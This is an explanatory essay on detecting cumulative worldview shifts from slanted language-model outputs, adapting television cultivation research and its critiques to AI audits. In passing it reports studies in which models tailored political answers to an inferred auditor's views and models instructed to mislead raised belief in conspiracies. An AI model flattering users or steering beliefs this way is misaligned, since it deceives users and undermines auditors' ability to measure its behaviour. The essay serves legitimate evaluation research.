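# Detecting worldview shifts caused by the sum of AI outputs when no single response persuades

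## What does it mean for AI output to shift a worldview when no single response persuades?

People bring everyday questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They ask whether to take a job, whether a neighbourhood is safe, or how to deal with a difficult parent. Most research on how these models influence people looks at single encounters, in which a model argues for something and the researchers check whether the reader is persuaded. But a model could also influence people more slowly, by leaning the same way in thousands of answers. Each answer could be reasonable enough that someone checking them one at a time would find nothing to object to, while the people who read them gradually came to see the world a little differently.

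*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone who has been offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather stay. They ask a model what to consider, and it lists points on both sides and leaves the choice to them. The list looks balanced, though it may spend four sentences on the career and one on the relationship, and the answer is defensible. Suppose an evaluator then asks the same model 10,000 neutral questions about work, crime and family, and counts the considerations it mentions. Career prospects appear in 80% of the answers about jobs, and ties to family and friends in 50%. The answers about crime mention precautions three times as often as they mention how rare crime is. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how counting across many answers would reveal the model's lean.

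A *slant* is a consistent tendency in AI outputs to favour one side, value or picture of the world over another. A *worldview shift* is a change in what people value or believe about the world.

### From slanted text to changed minds

Showing that AI outputs have shifted a worldview means showing that the outputs have a slant, that people receive a meaningful amount of the slanted content (called *exposure* here), and that their beliefs change as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can have a slant that hardly anyone encounters, and people can read slanted text for years without changing their minds.

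A *corpus-level audit* can establish slant by scoring a large body of outputs and reporting their distribution. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) did this for writing assistance. It combined request templates from real user prompts ("write a blog about ...") with 212 political issues and scored whether each answer favoured or opposed the issue. A model counted as having a clear stance when at least half of its answers on an issue fell into the same category. In November 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini leaned consistently for or against 111 of the 212 issues, although the prompts named them in neutral terms. Results like these go out of date as models change. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) covers six newer models and 107 propositions from the Swedish election, and the GPT model gave mostly neutral or ambivalent answers on 77 of them.

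They also concern only the models, as does a finding that sounds much closer to worldviews. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored below the 5,171 adults whose answers set the human norms. A user who wants help with a cover letter never sees the models' questionnaire answers, and the scores don't show whether the same negative outlook gets into the letter.

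Measuring how often people are exposed to a slant in AI output requires records of what they use AI for. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data released by the AI company Anthropic, found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with its model Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Business operations and homework each made up more than 3.5% of all conversations, so a slant in how a model writes about work has far more chances to reach people than a slant about a ballot measure. Outsiders rarely see such records. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot, which the company believes was the first of its kind, in which three outside groups analysed roughly 250,000 conversations under privacy protections.

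Without usage records, an auditor has to assume that users get the same answers as the audit, which can be wrong. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left under a default prompt and moved right when the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican. A conservative user may therefore get answers with a different slant from those in the audit, or with very little slant.

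Belief change is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires measuring people who received the slanted output and comparing them with similar people who did not. Rahman and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment with 200 US adults. Some discussed a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to support the person's reasoning without recommending anything. Others read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. Afterwards, the people who had chatted gave personal goals, especially self-enhancement, more weight relative to social goals than the readers did. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, a few minutes later.

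So a model that recommends nothing can change what people value, at least briefly. It is less clear whether a slant in the replies caused the change, since the experiment compared chatting with reading and did not vary what the replies emphasised. Each person also had only one conversation, so the experiment could not show whether hundreds of small influences add up. Television researchers took up that question decades ago with the hypothesis of *cultivation*, which holds that long exposure to a consistent body of messages moves people's picture of the world towards that of the messages.

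### Neighbouring problems

When a single message persuades someone, the evidence is in that message. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models instructed to mislead raised people's belief in conspiracy theories, and anyone who read one of those conversations could see which way the model was pushing. A *per-output classifier*, a program or model that scores each response without seeing the others, has evidence to detect in such conversations, but it may find none when a slant is spread across many responses. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* against inferring from acceptable outputs that long-term use is safe.

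AI output can shift a worldview without containing any false statements. Suppose burglary in a city has halved in ten years, and a model answers questions about living there with the correct number of burglaries but almost never mentions the fall. Every answer would pass a fact-check, but a reader could still come away thinking the city is getting worse.

Another worry is that AI makes everyone's writing or thinking alike. This loss of variety need not have a direction, since opinions can cluster in the middle without changing the average. People can also shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's priorities moved the same way, but the researchers detected no convergence in how people ranked their values or in the advice they wrote, so a test for sameness would have missed the shift.

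### Beliefs about facts, and values

A worldview includes factual beliefs, attitudes and values. An estimate of how many people in a hundred will be victims of a violent crime this year is a factual belief, and it can be checked against a correct answer. A view on whether most people can be trusted is closer to an attitude. Values, such as how much weight to give a career against a family, are even harder to settle with statistics. It would be natural to expect all three to move together, so that people who come to think crime is common also come to trust less.

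Correcting people's factual beliefs often doesn't change their attitudes. Americans, for example, overestimate the share of immigrants in the country. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) gave people the correct share in seven survey experiments. People's estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes to immigration didn't change.

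One explanation is that people did not base their attitudes on that particular fact. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) tests this idea. A language model asked people about a political attitude they held deeply and identified the belief they described as central to it. The model then wrote a factual argument against either that belief or another relevant belief the person had not mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effects were still there a week later. Arguments against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer.

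An evaluator therefore cannot use a survey of factual beliefs in place of a survey of values, or vice versa. This matters especially when slant works through emphasis. The person with the job offer already knows that moving would be good for their career and hard on their partner. An answer that dwells on the career may teach them nothing, and any effect it has will be on how much weight they give each consideration.

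### When a slant is a fault, and a changed belief a harm

Calling output slanted requires a *baseline* to compare it with, which could be the facts, public opinion, the user's own text or an earlier model. A model that mentions the safety of vaccines far more often than their dangers is heavily slanted if the baseline is equal time, but not if it is the medical evidence. Röttger and colleagues say that some of the bias they measure is desirable. Their 212 issues include domestic violence and white supremacy, and few people would want a model to be even-handed about those.

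Changed beliefs need the same care, since people often ask for advice in order to change their minds. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, looked for a standard that does not depend on which opinions are right. They chose the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the same poll before and after. They then had 4,088 Americans talk with six models. Most participants discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group chatted about travel. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to shift after the chats in the same direction as they had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

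The chats moved opinions in the same direction as the polls, which offers some reassurance to anyone who accepts deliberation as a good way to change one's mind. The reassurance is only partial because the polls also brought participants' opinions closer together, and the chats did not. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a match in direction is little evidence of how the change came about. Li and colleagues argue that whoever alleges harm must name the adverse outcome and then examine its relationship to AI use.

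### The statistics, in one example

Suppose 800 users of an AI assistant answer the question about violent crime. Half say 10 in a hundred and half say 20. The *mean*, or average, is 15. The *spread* is how far answers lie from the mean, usually measured by the *standard deviation* (SD). Here the SD is 5, because every answer is 5 away from the mean. If all 800 had said 15, the mean would be the same and the spread would be zero.

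Of the 800 people, the 400 who use the assistant heavily average 17 and the 400 who use it lightly average 13. A *correlation* expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no such link. In this example it is 0.4. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.41, between the opinions that models expressed when asked directly and the direction in which they pushed people's posts while editing them. A correlation of that size leaves room for exceptions. For example, the models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

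The gap between 17 and 13 could exist even if the assistant had no effect. Suppose half of the 800 live in high-crime neighbourhoods, where people average 19 however much they use the assistant, and the rest live in low-crime ones, where people average 11. If three quarters of the heavy users and only a quarter of the light users live in the high-crime neighbourhoods, the heavy users will average 17 and the light users 13. Neighbourhood is a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both exposure and belief and creates a false link between them. Li and colleagues point to a real study with this problem, a four-week chatbot trial in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so they could not tell whether it was the cause.

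*Random assignment* addresses confounders. Researchers could randomly choose 400 of the 800 people to use a version of the assistant that mentions danger more often, while the other 400 keep the ordinary version. Neighbourhood, income and everything else would then be split about evenly between the groups. If the first group averages 16 two months later and the second averages 15, the effect is 1 point, or 0.2 SD, since the SD is 5. Expressing effects in SDs lets researchers compare a study of crime estimates with a study of trust. Rahman and colleagues found shifts of 0.37 to 0.51 SD right after the chats.

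Different coin tosses would have given a slightly different result. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 of 100 repeated studies. Here the range is about 0.3 to 1.7 points. If it included zero, the data would be compatible with no effect.

Only 200 of the 400 people with the slanted assistant ever asked it about crime. The 1-point difference is an average over all 400, so it is an *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not the person received it. If the slant had no effect on the 200 who never asked about crime, it must have moved the other 200 by 2 points on average. Comparing those 200 directly with the control group could be misleading, because people who ask about crime may have been more worried about it to begin with.

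The gap between assignment and exposure can be wide. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on one economic policy. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069, but only 60% of the people assigned to the chatbot ever had a conversation in which the policy came up. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 SD.

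## How did television researchers measure the effect of a whole body of messages, and how large was it?

In the late 1960s George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, set out to learn how American television as a whole affected people's picture of the world. His project, Cultural Indicators, treated the networks' entire output of drama as one body of messages. Most television researchers at the time studied particular messages or types of programme, asking, for example, whether children became more aggressive after watching a violent cartoon.

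Researchers study the whole body of messages because some patterns exist only there. In *Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions of Social Reality* (1980), Gerbner, Gross and colleagues counted who hurt whom in eleven years of prime-time drama. For every older woman who committed violence, six suffered it, while older men were slightly more likely to commit violence than to suffer it. A single drama in which a burglar attacks an elderly woman is not unusual, but someone who watches for years sees older women suffer violence far more often than they commit it.

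Gerbner also thought that experiments were poorly suited to studying television. An experimenter shows a programme to one group and not to another, then looks for a change. But Swerdlow (1981), in *A Question of Impact*, reports that 98% of American homes had a television set, which was on for more than six hours a day, so researchers could hardly find a comparable group who had grown up without one. Television might also keep beliefs from changing, and an experiment that looks for change would miss that. These are good reasons to want another method, but Gerbner's lacked random assignment, which left it open to confounders.

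The project had three parts. *Institutional process analysis* examines why the messages take the form they do. *Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017) summarises its main argument, which is that private companies that need large audiences aim at the mainstream, so their programmes are similar. *Message system analysis* measures what the programmes contain. *Cultivation analysis*, the most studied of the three, compares the beliefs of people who watch a lot of television with those of people who watch little.

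### From a week of television to a survey question

Each year, usually in the autumn, the team recorded one week of network drama from the evenings and weekend mornings, including comedies, films and cartoons. By 1979 Gerbner and colleagues had analysed 1,674 programmes and 4,785 major characters. To check whether one week could represent a year of television, the team compiled a second sample of 365 programmes, one for each day of a year, and found no significant difference in the mix of networks, formats, story types or tone (comic or serious).

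After about four weeks of training, 12 to 16 coders then watched the recordings. They counted an act as violence only if it involved physical force or a credible threat of it, which excluded verbal abuse and idle threats. Slapstick counted, as did accidents and natural disasters, on the grounds that a scriptwriter had chosen to include them. Someone who thinks cartoon slapstick is harmless will find this definition too broad. Its breadth matters because about four in five characters in the weekend children's programmes took part in violence.

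The coders worked in pairs, and two pairs coded every programme independently. Counting how often they agreed would have flattered them, since people who guess also agree some of the time. Gerbner and colleagues therefore used a coefficient that allows for chance:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two pairs of coders disagree on 10% of cases, and guessing would have produced disagreement on 40%, the agreement coefficient is 0.75. In 1979 the coders reached 0.92 on whether a character was male or female, but only 0.57 on whether a character was "good" or "bad". The data on how television treats women are therefore more reliable than the data on how it treats villains.

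The team combined its codes into a yearly Violence Index. The index adds up the percentage of programmes with any violence, twice the number of violent episodes per programme, twice the number per hour, the percentage of major characters who commit or suffer violence, and the percentage who kill or die by violence. Critics said the index added unlike quantities and that the doubling was arbitrary. The team replied that in prime time the five numbers rise and fall together closely enough to form one scale. That is a fair answer to the first complaint, but it doesn't show that the index tracks what viewers take away from the programmes.

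A total can also hide opposing changes in its parts. In 1979 the index stood at 174, close to its 13-year average of 178. But between 1978 and 1979 it rose from 116 to 156 for programmes shown between eight and nine in the evening, and fell from 180 to 150 for those shown later. A researcher who sampled only one of those time slots would have missed the opposite trend in the other.

The researchers then compared the television world with official statistics. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters committed or suffered violence, while the census figures that the team used gave 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. The comparison is rough, because a character's involvement in violence during an eventful story differs from a person's risk in a year. The baseline is also uncertain, since other sources that the team cited ranged from 0.41 crimes per 100 people, based on police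 reports, to 3.3 in a survey that asked people whether they had been victims. Television's figure is far above all of these, so the conclusion that it overrepresents violence still holds. But a baseline that could be wrong by a factor of ten would be useless for detecting a slant of a few percentage points.

Finally, the researchers turned each discrepancy into a survey question with two answers, one closer to the statistics and one, the *television answer*, closer to the world on the screen. For example, they asked whether about one or about ten people in every 100 are involved in some kind of violence in any given week. Ten is the television answer. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* explains that the questions never mention television because the method doesn't depend on whether people know where their beliefs came from.

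Neither answer to that question is accurate. A rate of 0.32 crimes per 100 people per year is about 0.006 per week, so "one in 100" is about 160 times too high. Compared with the survey of victims, it is still about 16 times too high. Some violence is never recorded as a crime, so the true gap is smaller by an unknown amount. The question can show whether people lean towards the picture television presents, but someone who gives the "right" answer may still badly overestimate the danger.

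### Comparing heavy and light viewers

The researchers then compared the answers of heavy and light viewers. In their national surveys, light viewers watched less than two hours a day and heavy viewers about four hours or more. The *cultivation differential* is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do.

In March 1979 interviewers asked a national sample of American adults whether they agreed that "crime in the nation is rising". Agreeing was the television answer, and 94% of light viewers, 95% of medium viewers and 98% of heavy viewers gave it. The cultivation differential, which is the heavy viewers' percentage minus the light viewers', was therefore 4 percentage points.

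The gap was only four points, but nearly everyone agreed with the statement, so there was hardly any room for a larger one. Those who did not agree made up 6% of light viewers and 2% of heavy viewers, so light viewers were three times as likely not to agree. The gap also varied between groups. In cities of under 250,000 people, 89% of light viewers and 100% of heavy viewers agreed, a gap of 11 points. Among people with family incomes above $25,000, agreement was slightly lower among heavy viewers (95%) than light viewers (96%).

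The differential doesn't show why heavy and light viewers differ, so Gerbner's team repeated the comparison within groups of similar age, education, income and so on. They also calculated correlations that held sex, age, income, education, race, newspaper reading and how urban an area people lived in constant at the same time. On an index of five questions about crime and violence, including the two described above, these controls reduced the correlation between viewing and television answers from 0.16 to 0.10, a drop of more than a third.

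### Mainstreaming and resonance

By 1980 the team had found that the link between viewing and belief varied a lot between groups and was reversed in some. They proposed two hypotheses to explain this.

*Mainstreaming* is the hypothesis that heavy viewing brings the views of different groups closer together. For example, on the question about weekly violence, 84% of light viewers with low incomes gave the television answer, compared with 62% of light viewers with high incomes. This 22-point gap almost disappeared among heavy viewers. The low-income figure was still 84%, and the high-income figure was close to it.

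Groups can also converge from opposite sides. The team combined three questions about whether other people are fair, helpful and trustworthy into the Mean World Index. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful on average than white respondents. Heavy viewing was associated with more mistrust among white respondents but less among non-white respondents (a correlation of −0.10). Such opposite movements can cancel out, so a study that measured only the average might report no effect.

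A ceiling effect could also explain some of these patterns. When 84% of a group already gives the television answer, fewer people are left who could switch to it, so the gap between heavy and light viewers will tend to be smaller whether or not television has any effect. Gerbner and colleagues acknowledged that this could explain the income result, though they preferred their own explanation. A ceiling effect cannot explain the correlation that ran in the opposite direction.

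*Resonance* is the hypothesis that television has more effect on people whose lives match what they see on it. Someone who lives in a dangerous area gets what the team called a "double dose" of the message that the world is violent. The 1979 survey did not record local crime rates, so the team used income as a stand-in, assuming that poorer city dwellers lived in more dangerous neighbourhoods. The correlation between viewing and the five-question index was 0.26 for low-income city dwellers (0.13 after adjustment) and 0.05 for high-income city dwellers (zero after adjustment). A similar pattern appeared for the false statement that elderly people are the most likely victims of violent crime, with a cultivation differential of −3 points among adults under 30 and +13 among those over 55.

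Each hypothesis is reasonable, but together they are hard to refute. Mainstreaming predicts the largest gaps in groups whose light viewers are furthest from television's picture of the world, while resonance predicts them in groups whose lives are already closest to it. In the same survey, the team attributed the lack of a gap among low-income respondents on the weekly violence question to mainstreaming, and attributed the largest gap on an index that included that question, found among low-income city dwellers, to resonance. Gerbner and colleagues wrote that positive and negative correlations could both count as evidence of cultivation, depending on where a group started.

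The hypotheses become testable if researchers make their predictions before seeing the survey results. For mainstreaming, they would use the content analysis to say where the mainstream lies on a question, then predict which groups should move up to it and which should move down. For resonance, they would say in advance which groups' lives resemble what television shows, and measure that similarity directly. An evaluator who suspects that a language model is making its users' views more alike would need to do the same.

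### How large is the effect?

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one estimate. In the 1990s, Morgan and Shanahan's *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* did this for the first 20 years of cultivation studies and found an average effect of 0.09, expressed as a correlation. Given the studies' sample sizes, chance could account for much of the variation between them, but none of the explanations that Morgan and Shanahan tested accounted for the rest.

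The largest meta-analysis is *Television, Continuity, and Change*, which Erik Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan published in 2021. It covers five decades and 3,842 effects from 406 separate samples, an average of more than nine per sample. Effects from the same sample are not independent, because the same people answered all the questions, so a simple average would count one sample as if it were several. The meta-analysis therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error in each effect, differences between effects within a sample, and differences between samples. The overall estimate was r = 0.107.

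Three conversions make that number easier to judge.

- Squaring it gives 0.011, so viewing accounts statistically for about 1.1% of the variation in people's answers.
- If half of a population are heavy viewers and half are light viewers, the two groups' averages differ by about 0.22 SD.
- If that population splits evenly on a question with two answers, about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers give the television answer.

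In the earlier example of 800 users of an AI assistant, a correlation of 0.4 corresponded to a gap of 4 in a hundred between heavy and light users. With a correlation of 0.107, the gap would be about 1 in a hundred. The cultivation differential tends to make the same relationship look bigger because it compares only heavy and light viewers, leaving out the medium viewers, who made up more than 40% of the national samples.

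The estimate stayed stable over the decades and hardly varied with the many study characteristics that Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan examined. They did find larger effects when researchers measured people's total viewing rather than their viewing of one genre, such as crime drama. Gerbner would have expected this, since he believed that the influential patterns were common to all kinds of programme. But the effect of total viewing has weakened over time, perhaps because viewers no longer share the same few channels.

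Smaller samples also gave larger effects, which is a common sign of *publication bias*, the tendency of studies with striking results to be published more often than others. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, which is nearly twice the overall estimate. If journals mostly accept significant results, the small studies they publish will be those that overestimated the effect. But small studies might find larger effects for another reason, such as measuring viewing more carefully, so the pattern alone does not prove that the estimate is inflated.

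Corrections for publication bias in other fields suggest how much the television effect might shrink. Bartoš (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine*, reports that adjusting for this bias reduced the median effect in psychology meta-analyses from 0.37 SD to 0.26, a cut of about 30%, and in economics from 0.20 to 0.07. A 30% cut would reduce the 0.22 SD for television to about 0.15, and r = 0.107 to about 0.075. These are not corrected estimates for cultivation, but they show that an effect of this size could shrink considerably without vanishing.

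Social media are a closer comparison to AI than television is, because different users see different content. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined 460 effects from 66 samples and found an overall effect of 0.123, equivalent to a difference of about 0.25 SD between two groups of equal size. Exposure to specific types of content had larger effects than general use, the reverse of the result for television. This may be because an hour on social media has no typical content, unlike an hour of network television in the past, or because people look for content that fits what they already believe. Effects were larger in younger samples and in Asian samples, and smaller when researchers measured active use.

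The three meta-analyses agree closely, but they are not independent checks. Morgan and Shanahan worked on all three, and Morgan also co-wrote the 1980 report with Gerbner. The meta-analyses draw on many studies by other people, but the television studies in the first presumably overlap with those in the second. They provide strong evidence of a small positive correlation in the published research.

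### Does a small effect matter?

Defenders of cultivation research argue that an effect of this size matters more than it seems to, partly because comparing heavy and light viewers understates television's influence, since light viewers have also spent years watching television and talking to people who watch it. The Museum of Broadcast Communications calls it remarkable that researchers find any difference at all. Suppose light viewers watch one hour a day, heavy viewers watch five, and each additional hour has the same effect. If the two groups differ by 0.22 SD, then someone who watches three hours a day, about the American average in the 1970s, has moved about 0.16 SD from where they would be with no television. Comparing heavy and light viewers would not reveal that shift in the average person.

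Defenders also point out that television reaches nearly everyone. Suppose 48% of a population is worried enough about crime to support longer prison sentences. If worry follows a bell curve and everyone becomes just 0.1 SD more worried, support rises to about 52%, a majority, even though most people are on the same side as before.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they assume that viewing causes the difference between heavy and light viewers. If it doesn't, the difference is not an effect of television, however many people watch. The first argument also makes cultivation harder to test. If shared exposure can make a real effect barely visible, then a study that finds no difference between heavy and light viewers is not evidence against cultivation either.

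The main reply is that confounding could produce the whole correlation. Swerdlow noted in 1981 that the heaviest viewers tended to have lower incomes and less education, which might itself explain how they differed from other people. If a third factor is the only thing connecting viewing with a belief, the correlation between them equals the product of that factor's correlations with each. A factor that correlates at 0.33 with both would produce a correlation of 0.109, slightly more than the 0.107 in the meta-analysis. In the surveys that Gerbner's team used, education correlated at −0.28 with mistrust, so education alone would produce the whole 0.107 if it correlated at about −0.38 with viewing. Several weaker factors together could also produce it.

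Researchers can adjust for education because surveys record it, but they can't adjust for things they haven't measured, such as temperament or how dangerous someone's street is. Anxious people, for example, may stay at home and watch more television. One modest hidden factor, or a few, could explain a correlation of 0.107, whereas a correlation of 0.5 would require a very powerful one, and it would be fair to ask a sceptic to name it.

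Confounding could also explain some of the meta-analytic results that seem to support cultivation. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan take the stable effect over five decades as a sign of an enduring relationship between television's messages and people's beliefs. But television changed enormously in that time, so the stable correlation might come from lasting differences between people who watch a lot and people who watch little. Total viewing also correlates more strongly with beliefs than genre viewing does, perhaps because it is more closely tied to income, age and free time. The size of the correlation cannot show whether cultivation or confounding is responsible, and researchers have since tried reanalyses and causal tests.

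### The same method applied to language models

Each of Gerbner's steps has a counterpart for AI output.

| Step | Television | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Study the institution | Ownership, advertising, the need for a mass audience | Training data, human ratings, the developer's rules, the instructions a business adds |
| Sample the messages | One week of network drama | Answers to prompts that represent what people really ask |
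| Code them | Pairs of trained coders record violence and its victims | People or another model record which considerations, risks and positions appear |
| Compare with a baseline | Characters in violence against crime statistics | How often answers mention a danger against how common it is |
| Write survey questions | One option is the television answer | One option is closer to the picture in the model's answers |
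| Compare groups | Heavy and light viewers, by hours a day | Heavy and light users, by conversations on the topic |

In the invented audit, the model's answers stressed precautions against crime more than its rarity. Researchers running a Gerbner-style study would then ask people to estimate the risk of burglary, offering one answer near the official rate and another well above it. The cultivation differential for that model would be the percentage of heavy users who chose the higher answer minus the percentage of light users who did.

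The analogy between television and chatbots is weakest at the sampling step. When Gerbner's team recorded a week of television, they had the same programmes the public had watched, because everyone could see the same broadcast. A chatbot's replies are private, and each one depends on the prompt and the earlier conversation, so the answers an auditor collects only approximate what people have read.

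Because AI replies are private and differ between users, researchers should measure exposure by counting conversations on the relevant topic rather than total use. Television researchers could count hours of viewing because they assumed that an hour contained roughly the same messages for every viewer. But two people may each have 500 conversations a year with the same model, one about spreadsheets and the other about whether to leave a marriage. If the model has a slant on relationships, the first person will hardly have encountered it. The social media result also supports counting by topic, since specific content mattered more than general use.

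Counting by topic has its own problem, because users choose their topics and partly shape the answers. Television viewers could choose a channel, but their fears didn't affect the script. An AI user who already fears crime may phrase a question in a way that invites a worried reply, so a correlation between what people read and what they believe could arise because their beliefs shaped the replies.

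AI is easier to study in other respects. Cultivation researchers usually had to ask people how much they watched, whereas an AI company can count conversations from its records. Many people still don't use chatbots, so researchers can compare them with users, although the two groups will differ in other ways. Researchers can also give two groups different versions of a model, which nobody could do with the national television networks.

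Private replies can still have a common slant. Cable and satellite divided the television audience among dozens of channels, but the Museum of Broadcast Communications argued that this would not weaken cultivation if the messages stayed the same, and that many of the new channels offered more of the same kinds of programme. Callanan and Rosenberger add that 50 companies produced 90% of American media in 1983 and only six did by 2011. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since millions of different conversations go to a small number of models. Those conversations share a slant to the extent that a model's tendencies persist when the prompt changes, which an auditor can measure by asking about the same subject in many different ways.

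## Did heavy viewing cause the beliefs?

In the late 1970s Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald went door to door in Toronto, asking people which programmes they had watched in the past week and how afraid they were of becoming victims of crime. Across the whole sample, as in the American ones, people who watched more television were more afraid. But when Doob and Macdonald took into account how much crime there was in each neighbourhood, viewing no longer predicted fear, as Jamieson and Romer recount in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (2014). People in high-crime neighbourhoods tended to watch more television, and they had good reason to be afraid.

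Gerbner's team replied that television has a stronger effect on people in dangerous areas because it matches what they experience. In the high-crime part of the inner city, heavier viewers were still more afraid than lighter viewers, as this resonance hypothesis predicts. But a link in one area out of several could be chance, and the heavier viewers may have lived on the area's more dangerous streets. Testing the hypothesis required a new sample.

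Later work suggests that local crime does not explain every link between television and fear. In *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime*, Romer, Jamieson and Aday (2003) used national surveys and a survey of more than 2,300 people in Philadelphia, and found that people who watched local television news were more afraid of crime, independently of local crime rates. But local news reports real crimes in the viewer's own city, while Gerbner's hypothesis was about television as a whole, including fiction.

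### Why one control at a time is not enough

When Gerbner's team compared heavy and light viewers within groups, it often grouped them by one characteristic at a time, such as education, then sex, then age. If the gap between heavy and light viewers remained in each comparison, none of these characteristics seemed able to explain it.

An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose television has no effect, but leaving school early and living on a dangerous street each make people watch more and fear crime more. Of 800 people, 200 have neither disadvantage, 200 only left school early, 200 only live on a dangerous street, and 200 have both. Among people with neither disadvantage, 20% are heavy viewers and 40% give the television answer. Those shares are 50% and 55% among people with one disadvantage, and 80% and 70% among people with both.

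Overall, 59.5% of the heavy viewers and 50.5% of the light viewers then give the television answer, a gap of 9 percentage points. Among people with the same schooling, the gap is still about 5 points, because the heavy viewers are more likely to live on dangerous streets. It is also about 5 points among people on similar streets, because heavy and light viewers differ in schooling. The gap falls to zero when the researcher compares people who match on both schooling and street.

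Gerbner and colleagues conceded in 1980 that each control might explain part of a link between viewing and belief, and that using all of them at once might remove it. Michael Hughes (1980) and Paul Hirsch (1980, 1981) reanalysed the General Social Survey, a large national survey that Gerbner's team had relied on, using several controls at once. They found that the cultivation effects disappeared. They attributed the original links to income and education, because people with low incomes or little education both watched more television and trusted others less.

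In some datasets, the effects survive statistical controls. Potter's (1994) critique of the field's methods, *Cultivation Theory and Research*, lists several examples. In a 1977 analysis by Gerbner's team, controlling for six variables at once reduced the median of four correlations from 0.16 to about 0.10. A correlation of 0.14 between children's viewing and sexist views remained after controls for school grade, IQ, and the father's occupation and education.

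Potter doubts that such controls could have removed much of the confounding, because researchers often recorded both viewing and the control variables in a few broad categories. If a survey records only whether people have some college education, the group without it includes both people who left school at 14 and people who finished high school. Differences in schooling can still produce a correlation between viewing and beliefs within that group, even though the control is supposed to hold schooling constant. A weak correlation that remains after rough controls could therefore come from differences the controls missed.

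Controls can also remove part of a real effect. Suppose television makes people afraid, and fear makes them give up their evening activities. A researcher who compares only people with equally busy evenings will then miss some of television's effect. To choose the right controls, researchers need an account of what causes what, and Potter complains that cultivation theory gave them little guidance.

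### The frightened non-viewers

Hirsch also separated people who watched no television from those who watched a little. The non-viewers were the most fearful group, though they should have been the least fearful if television made people fearful. They also scored highest on alienation and on *anomie*, a sense that society lacks direction and that life is getting worse.

This result meant that fear did not simply rise with viewing, contrary to the assumption behind a single correlation coefficient. It did not mean that Gerbner's team had exaggerated the gap between heavy and light viewers, since counting fearful non-viewers as light viewers would make that gap smaller.

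Defenders of cultivation can reply that non-viewers were a small and unusual group in a country where nearly everyone had a television. One of Gerbner's colleagues had already published a study of who they were. The reply is fair, but if non-viewers are fearful for reasons unrelated to television, people who watch six hours a day may be too.

### Does mainstreaming answer the critics?

In a broader reply to Hughes and Hirsch, Gerbner's team argued that mainstreaming could raise mistrust in one group and lower it in another, leaving an overall correlation of zero. The arithmetic is correct, and it gives researchers a good reason to look at groups separately.

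Heavier viewing went with less mistrust among non-white respondents, which the team attributed to mainstreaming. Potter calls this part of the explanation absurd. He argues that it would require these respondents to see the world as so hostile that even television's violent world was reassuring by comparison.

That goes a little too far, because a drama full of violence can still show loyal friends and honest police, so it might reassure someone who trusts nobody. But to show this, Gerbner's team would have needed to measure how trustworthy people on television are. Potter adds that the pattern didn't hold across groups even within the same article. Viewing was correlated with anomie among people with some college education (0.14), but he found no matching negative correlation among people who had not finished high school.

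Mustafaj and Van den Bulck (2021), in *Revisiting Cultivation as a Gravitational Process*, tested mainstreaming more fairly by stating which groups should differ and in which direction. They reasoned that people in countries with generous welfare systems would be less fearful and more trusting, and therefore further from television's picture of a dangerous world. Heavy viewing should then be more strongly linked to fear and mistrust in those countries. They used responses from more than 51,000 people in 27 countries to the 2010 round of the European Social Survey.

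Mustafaj and Van den Bulck examined four outcomes: feeling unsafe after dark, trust in others, worry about violent crime and worry about burglary. Differences between countries explained a significant part of the variation in how viewing related to these outcomes. After allowing for those differences, they found that viewing still tended to be linked to two of the four. For some outcomes, the links were stronger where mainstreaming predicted they would be.

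This is better evidence than an explanation found after the results were in, but it still comes from comparing people who chose to watch different amounts of television. The basic controls were gender, age and education. They left out neighbourhood crime, the factor that had mattered in Toronto.

### How much television makes someone a heavy viewer?

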